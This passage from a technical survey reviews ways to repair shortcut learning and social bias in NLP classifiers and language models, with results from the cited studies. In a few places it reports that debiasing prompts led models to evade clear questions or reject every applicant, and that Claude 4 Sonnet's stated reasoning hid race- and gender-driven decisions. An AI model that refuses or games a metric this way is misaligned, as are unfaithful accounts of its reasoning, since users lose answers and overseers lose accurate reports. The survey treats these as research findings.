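Here b comes from the cue-only model and p from the main model. Suppose a hypothesis contains "never", and the cue-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. If the right answer is contradiction, its combined probability is already 0.8 when the main model is undecided, so the main model learns little from the example. If the right answer is entailment, its combined probability starts at 0.1, and it only reaches 0.47 even if the main model gives entailment 0.8 and the other labels 0.1 each. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the cue-only model gets wrong. After training, the developer uses the main model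 alone.

The derivation assumes that, given the label, the cue is independent of the rest of the text. Negation in NLI breaks this assumption. A contradictory hypothesis with "never" often repeats the premise's claim, as in "The actor never paid the doctor", while one without "never" has to change the claim some other way.

The developer also has to know the cue to build the cue-only model. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) removes this requirement by using a weak model that picks up whatever easy patterns the data contain. Learning from Failure is similar, but trains the biased model and the main model together. It weights each example by the biased model's loss divided by the sum of the two models' losses. Suppose the main model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5. The weight is about 0.81 if the biased model gives that answer a probability of 0.05, and about 0.07 if it gives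 0.95.

These automatic versions cannot distinguish a misleading cue from good evidence that is easy to learn, such as "delicious" in a restaurant review. Once the weak model has learned to use such a word, training rewards the main model less for using it too.

### Predicting the text from the label

A *generative classifier* learns the probability of a text given a label, p(x | y), whereas an ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given a text, p(y | x). The generative classifier then chooses the label with the highest p(x | y) · p(y). In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) built one for online comments by training a small language model to predict each comment word by word after a marker for its label. To classify a new comment, they compared how probable its words were after the "toxic" and "harmless" markers.

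Training a generative classifier may help because a cue alone does not satisfy its training objective. An ordinary classifier learns little more from examples that already fit its cue, but a generative classifier still has to predict all the other words. Li and colleagues measured how strongly each kind of comment still changed the model. The effect of comments that followed the cue soon faded in the ordinary classifier but not in the generative one.

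They compared the methods on Civil Comments without using group labels, even for choosing settings:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Learning from Failure | 87.9% | 49.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 89.2% | 55.6% |
| Equal sampling of toxic and harmless comments | 90.1% | 58.1% |
| Generative classifier | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Just Train Twice gained only 2.3 points, and when classifying hair color in photographs, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 50.5% to 42.1%. This supports Liu and colleagues' warning about tuning, but Li and colleagues also trained every network from scratch, which may have weakened the method. Sampling the two classes equally worked better than Just Train Twice.

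The generative classifier had the highest worst-group accuracy but lost nearly 11 points of average accuracy, which few websites would accept. With the network's design and size held fixed, worst-group accuracy was 35.7% when the network predicted the label from the text and 61.4% when it predicted the text from the label, so neither design nor size explains the difference. Adding text prediction as a side task to the ordinary classifier did not help (35.4%).

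The generative approach is not always safer either. In simulations by Li and colleagues with an intended feature and a spurious one, it relied on whichever features varied least within a class. When the intended feature was made noisier, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one both in the original domain and after a shift. The intended features of text may often be the noisy ones, since sarcasm takes many forms while a word such as "idiot" is a fairly consistent sign of toxicity.

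### Removing a concept from the representation

A developer can try to remove a concept such as gender or race from a model's internal representations, instead of discouraging the model from using it. In early work on word vectors, Bolukbasi and colleagues computed a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she". They then removed the component along that direction from each gender-neutral word, so that "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he".

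Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that much of the gender information remained in the word vectors. "Nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because removing one direction hardly changes the distances between words. When a clustering algorithm split the altered vectors of the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations into two groups, the groups matched the words' original associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the removal. A classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original association of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy.

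These were the most gendered words in the vocabulary, so the figures would be lower for typical words. Software will not necessarily use the traces, and less biased vectors did make Zhao and colleagues' pronoun resolver much less stereotyped. But Gonen and Goldberg point out that a résumé classifier could learn to favor one set of male-associated words and extend the preference to others without using the direction that the developer removed. A test based on that direction would not detect the preference.

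Karvonen and Marks applied a newer method, *affine concept editing*, to the hiring bias that appeared in realistic prompts. It works on a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each piece of text:

1. Run the model on texts that signal one group and on texts that signal the other. At each layer, average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
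3. Find where the two averages lie along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. Whenever the model runs, move every activation v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u, where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u.

Suppose the averages lie at 3 and 1, so b = 2. Activations at 2.7 and 0.8 both move to 2, and everything perpendicular to u stays the same. Deleting the component along u would move both to 0, which may be far from any value that later layers normally receive. In early trials, deletion left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

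Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal directions for race and gender together, at every layer and every position in the text. In four open models, the gaps in interview rates fell to less than one percentage point in most settings and below 2.5 points in all. The directions came from short synthetic scenarios that stated race and gender outright or signaled them through names, but they also worked on real résumés that signaled race only through a college. This is good evidence that the repair transfers, though only within hiring decisions about the groups they tested.

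The method lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.10 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 in Gemma-3 12B. It also requires access to the model's activations, so an employer that rents a commercial model can't apply it.

Another approach reduces the influence of particular neurons. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*, argue that permanently removing neurons leaves a model unable to adapt when the conversation changes. Their system instead masks neurons temporarily, depending on the context.

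### When the edit fails in another format

Nguyen and Tan (2025) obtained less encouraging results in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They had Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B make yes-or-no decisions about invented university and job applicants whose names suggested one of four racial groups. Their bias score, which runs from 0 to 50, measures how much the decisions vary by race when the qualifications stay the same.

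They searched for a *race subspace*, a set of directions that carries the model's information about race. To test a candidate subspace, they swapped its contents between two applicants and checked whether the decision changed as it would if the applicants had swapped names. To remove the bias, they then replaced its contents for each applicant with the average over all races. The table shows the results of using a subspace found on Gemma's university admissions decisions in other settings. The first row shows the original setting.

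| Setting | Bias score: before, after | Acceptance rate: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, profile in sentences | 13.5, 5.8 | 55%, 60% |
| Hiring | 7.3, 2.7 | 66%, 70% |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.5, 3.1 | 41%, 4% |
| Admissions, race stated outright | 22.3, 4.8 | 54%, 74% |

With a bulleted list, the edited model rejected nearly everyone, and a model that rejects everyone has a bias score of 0. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging the layer's entire contents lowered the score about as much (to 5.1), so the improvement did not depend on the race subspace. The edit appears to transfer to hiring, although deleting a random subspace of the same size also reduced the score there, to 4.0.

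Nguyen and Tan conclude that a model may represent race differently when the task changes slightly. Their method may also have removed much besides race, because the subspace had 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Karvonen and Marks instead moved activations along a single direction for race and another for gender. They also used larger models and derived their directions from more varied scenarios. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so a developer can't assume that a direction found with one prompt will work with another.

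### Asking the model to be fair

The simplest repair is an instruction not to discriminate. It worked in Karvonen and Marks' simple prompts but failed once they added details about the employer. In the small models Nguyen and Tan tested, it sometimes increased bias or led the model to make the same decision for nearly everyone. Telling Gemma not to discriminate by race, gender or religion raised its bias score in hiring from 8.6 to 20.3. Gemma rejected every job applicant when told that such characteristics must not influence its decision. In admissions, the first instruction made Llama accept almost everyone, which lowered its bias score from 14.2 to 0.9.

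A similar problem affects tests in which a model may decline to answer. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. In its ambiguous questions the right answer is "unknown". In its clear questions the text gives the answer. For the clear questions, BBQ's bias score is

2 · (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

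Suppose a model has enough information to answer 100 questions, but it answers "unknown" to 80 of them and splits the other 20 evenly between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers. Its bias score is a perfect 0, even though it failed to answer most of the questions.

The researchers tried several kinds of debiasing prompt, and the table shows two. In one, they asked GPT-3.5 to reason about bias first, and in the other, they added a short phrase to Mistral 7B's prompt.

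| Model | Ambiguous questions right: before, after | Clear questions right: before, after | Clear questions answered "unknown": before, after | Bias score on clear questions: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78.6%, 98.0% | 89.1%, 71.5% | 7.1%, 26.8% | 1.9%, 1.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.9%, 90.0% | 77.3%, 17.1% | 13.4%, 77.1% | 4.7%, 3.1% |

Both bias scores improved, but both models became much worse at answering clear questions. The prompts seem to have made the models avoid the subject. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B to identify bias, it labeled more than 90% of the unbiased answers as biased. These are older models, and newer ones may follow such instructions more sensibly, but a test without clear questions would not show whether they do.

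Bias has to be measured in a model's decisions, because its explanations may not show it. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and neither appeared in the model's written reasoning.

### Averaging over edited inputs

A user can also remove a cue's influence without relying on the model to follow an instruction. In *counterfactual test-time augmentation*, an editing model writes one version of the input for each value of the cue, and the user averages the classifier's answers:

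f(x) = Σ wₛ · M(xₛ)

Here xₛ is the text with the cue set to s, M is the model's predicted probability, and the weights wₛ add up to 1. If the edits are perfect and the weights don't depend on the original cue, the result can't depend on it either.

For example, suppose a biography's job description alone makes it 80% likely to belong to an attorney. The model learned from data in which 95% of attorneys were men, 95% of paralegals were women, and the two jobs were equally common. Its odds for attorney are therefore 19 times too high for the male version of the biography (a probability of 0.987) and 19 times too low for the female version (0.174). The equally weighted average is 0.58, far from 0.80, but Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, equal weights still rank the biographies correctly.

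The best weight for each version is the probability of its cue value in the training data, given the rest of the text. Here the male version has a weight of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, and the female version has a weight of 0.23. The weighted average is 0.77 × 0.987 + 0.23 × 0.174 = 0.80.

Users usually don't have the training data, so Matton and colleagues estimate the weights from the probability the language model assigns to each edited text. This works only if the model's text probabilities reflect the same data as its answers, and if the edited versions differ in probability only because of the cue. An awkwardly worded edit, for example, would get too little weight. Their system therefore runs three checks on unlabeled texts and uses equal weights if the cue has little effect, if one version nearly always gets most of the weight, or if the weights don't rise and fall with the model's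 answers as they should.

The researchers also tested the method on grading mathematical solutions, where the cue was a user's opinion of whether the solution was correct. In the test data, this opinion was usually wrong. The table gives AUROC averaged over the six models. The fine-tuned rows show results for models the researchers had trained on labels that matched the cue.

| Task | No repair | Averaging over edits | Fine-tuning on balanced data |
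|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, fine-tuned | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Grading, fine-tuned | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Occupation, not fine-tuned | 0.762 | 0.792 | not applicable |
| Grading, not fine-tuned | 0.113 | 0.609 | not applicable |

Without fine-tuning, the models mostly echoed the user's opinion, and averaging removed much of this tendency. Averaging helped only a little with gender, because the models had relied on it much less to begin with.

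These tests reversed the link between cue and label but kept everything else the same, which matches the method's assumptions. A real domain shift also changes subjects and writing styles. To use the method, the user must know the cue and all its possible values, and be able to change the cue without changing anything else. This is feasible for a stated opinion but difficult for a dialect. The method also takes several model calls per answer.

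### Does a repair survive further training?

Developers often fine-tune a model that somebody else has prepared, so a repair is more useful if it lasts through fine-tuning. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested this with RoBERTa in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They first trained the model on one hate speech dataset while penalizing predictions that changed when they removed a group word. They then fine-tuned it on another dataset without further repair.

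The two datasets came from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The table gives the false-alarm gap on artificial sentences, which adds up how far each group's false-alarm rate is from the overall rate. It also gives the share of harmless New York Times sentences that the final model accepted, among those mentioning a group.

| Training | Final dataset Gab: gap, accepted | Final dataset Stormfront: gap, accepted |
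|---|---|---|
| Final dataset only | 20.0, 72.1% | 11.5, 73.1% |
| Other dataset first, no repair | 14.0, 66.7% | 8.3, 77.0% |
| Other dataset first, with repair | 12.2, 75.3% | 6.9, 81.2% |
| Final dataset only, with repair | 4.2, 81.2% | 3.8, 83.7% |

The earlier repair had a modest lasting effect. Much of the drop in the gap also occurred when the first round of training included no repair, and the remaining difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Repairing the model on the final dataset worked far better, but on Gab it reduced the F1 score for detecting hate speech from 49.6 to 43.4, while the model with the earlier repair scored 49.9.

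Repairs transferred less well to a different task. Jin and colleagues repaired gender bias in a model that predicted occupations from biographies, then fine-tuned it to resolve pronouns. The resulting model had a gap of 9.3 points between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped WinoBias sentences. This was smaller than the 10.5-point gap after the same two rounds of training without the repair, but larger than the 8.0-point gap of a model trained only on pronouns. Trying to repair three kinds of bias in one model was unstable, and one combination of methods ruined the pronoun resolver in five of six runs.

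Freezing the repaired part of the network helped preserve the repair when the final dataset was Gab. When the final dataset was Stormfront, however, freezing reduced the share of accepted New York Times sentences from 81.2% to 64.6%. The researchers suggest that a frozen network has less capacity to learn the new task and relies on simple cues instead.

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, tested transfer to new datasets without further training. They trained an NLI model on SNLI together with a second classifier that received only the hypothesis, and adjusted the model's representation of the hypothesis to make that classifier fail. They derived this method from a generative objective, predicting the premise from the hypothesis and the label, which a model cannot do using cues in the hypothesis alone.

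The method improved accuracy on nine of 12 other NLI test sets, by less than two points on eight of them and by 6.5 points on the ninth. On a subset of SNLI chosen because the hypothesis alone doesn't reveal the answer, accuracy fell by 1.75 points, although the method should help on such examples. The researchers also chose the settings for each test set using labeled examples from that dataset, which a developer facing an unknown domain would not have. Stronger settings transferred better but reduced accuracy on SNLI more.

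### What limits the repairs

Before a repair can target a cue, someone has to find that cue, either by hand or with an automated search such as UNMASK. Methods that automatically look for exceptions avoid this step in training, but a developer without group labels can't easily tell whether they have worked. For social bias, those labels may require information about users' race or gender that a company does not have and may not be allowed to collect.

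A repair can lower accuracy in two ways. If a cue was informative in the original domain, a model that stops using it should do somewhat worse there, and that loss is a tradeoff for doing better elsewhere. Lower scores on an unrelated test such as MMLU mean that the repair has damaged something else. Developers can't tell the two apart from average accuracy in the original domain, so they also need to test examples that go against the cue and some tasks in which the cue plays no part.

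A model can also replace a repaired shortcut with another one. Suppose one cue in a dataset predicts the right label 95% of the time and another 90%. If the data are balanced so that the first cue no longer predicts the label, the second becomes the easiest rule, and a model that follows it will still score 90% on the ordinary test. This may explain the new shortcuts that appeared after BERT's training on HANS-like pairs, after Jia and Liang's retraining and during safety training. Tests of a repaired model should therefore use examples that differ from the repair data in both wording and source.

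The table compares the main repairs by what they require and how well they have transferred.

| Repair | What the developer needs | Evidence of transfer | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual or balanced data | A known cue that can be edited or counted | Strong when only the cue's link to the label changes | Other cues remain |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all training examples | Covers new mixes of the same groups | Fails if the network memorizes the data |
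| Just Train Twice | Group labels for a small validation set | Weak on Civil Comments without those labels | Gives mislabeled examples more weight |
| Training against a biased model | A known cue, or a weak model that finds one | Mostly small gains across NLI datasets | May suppress good evidence |
| Generative classifier | No knowledge of the cue | Best worst group on Civil Comments | Average accuracy 11 points lower |
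| Concept editing | Access to activations and examples of each group | Good across hiring prompts in one study, poor across formats in another | Up to 3.7 points on MMLU |
| Fairness instructions | Only a prompt | Unreliable when the prompt changes | Evasive or uniform answers |
| Averaging over edited inputs | A known cue, all its values and a reliable editor | Strong when only the cue's link to the label changes | Several model calls per answer |
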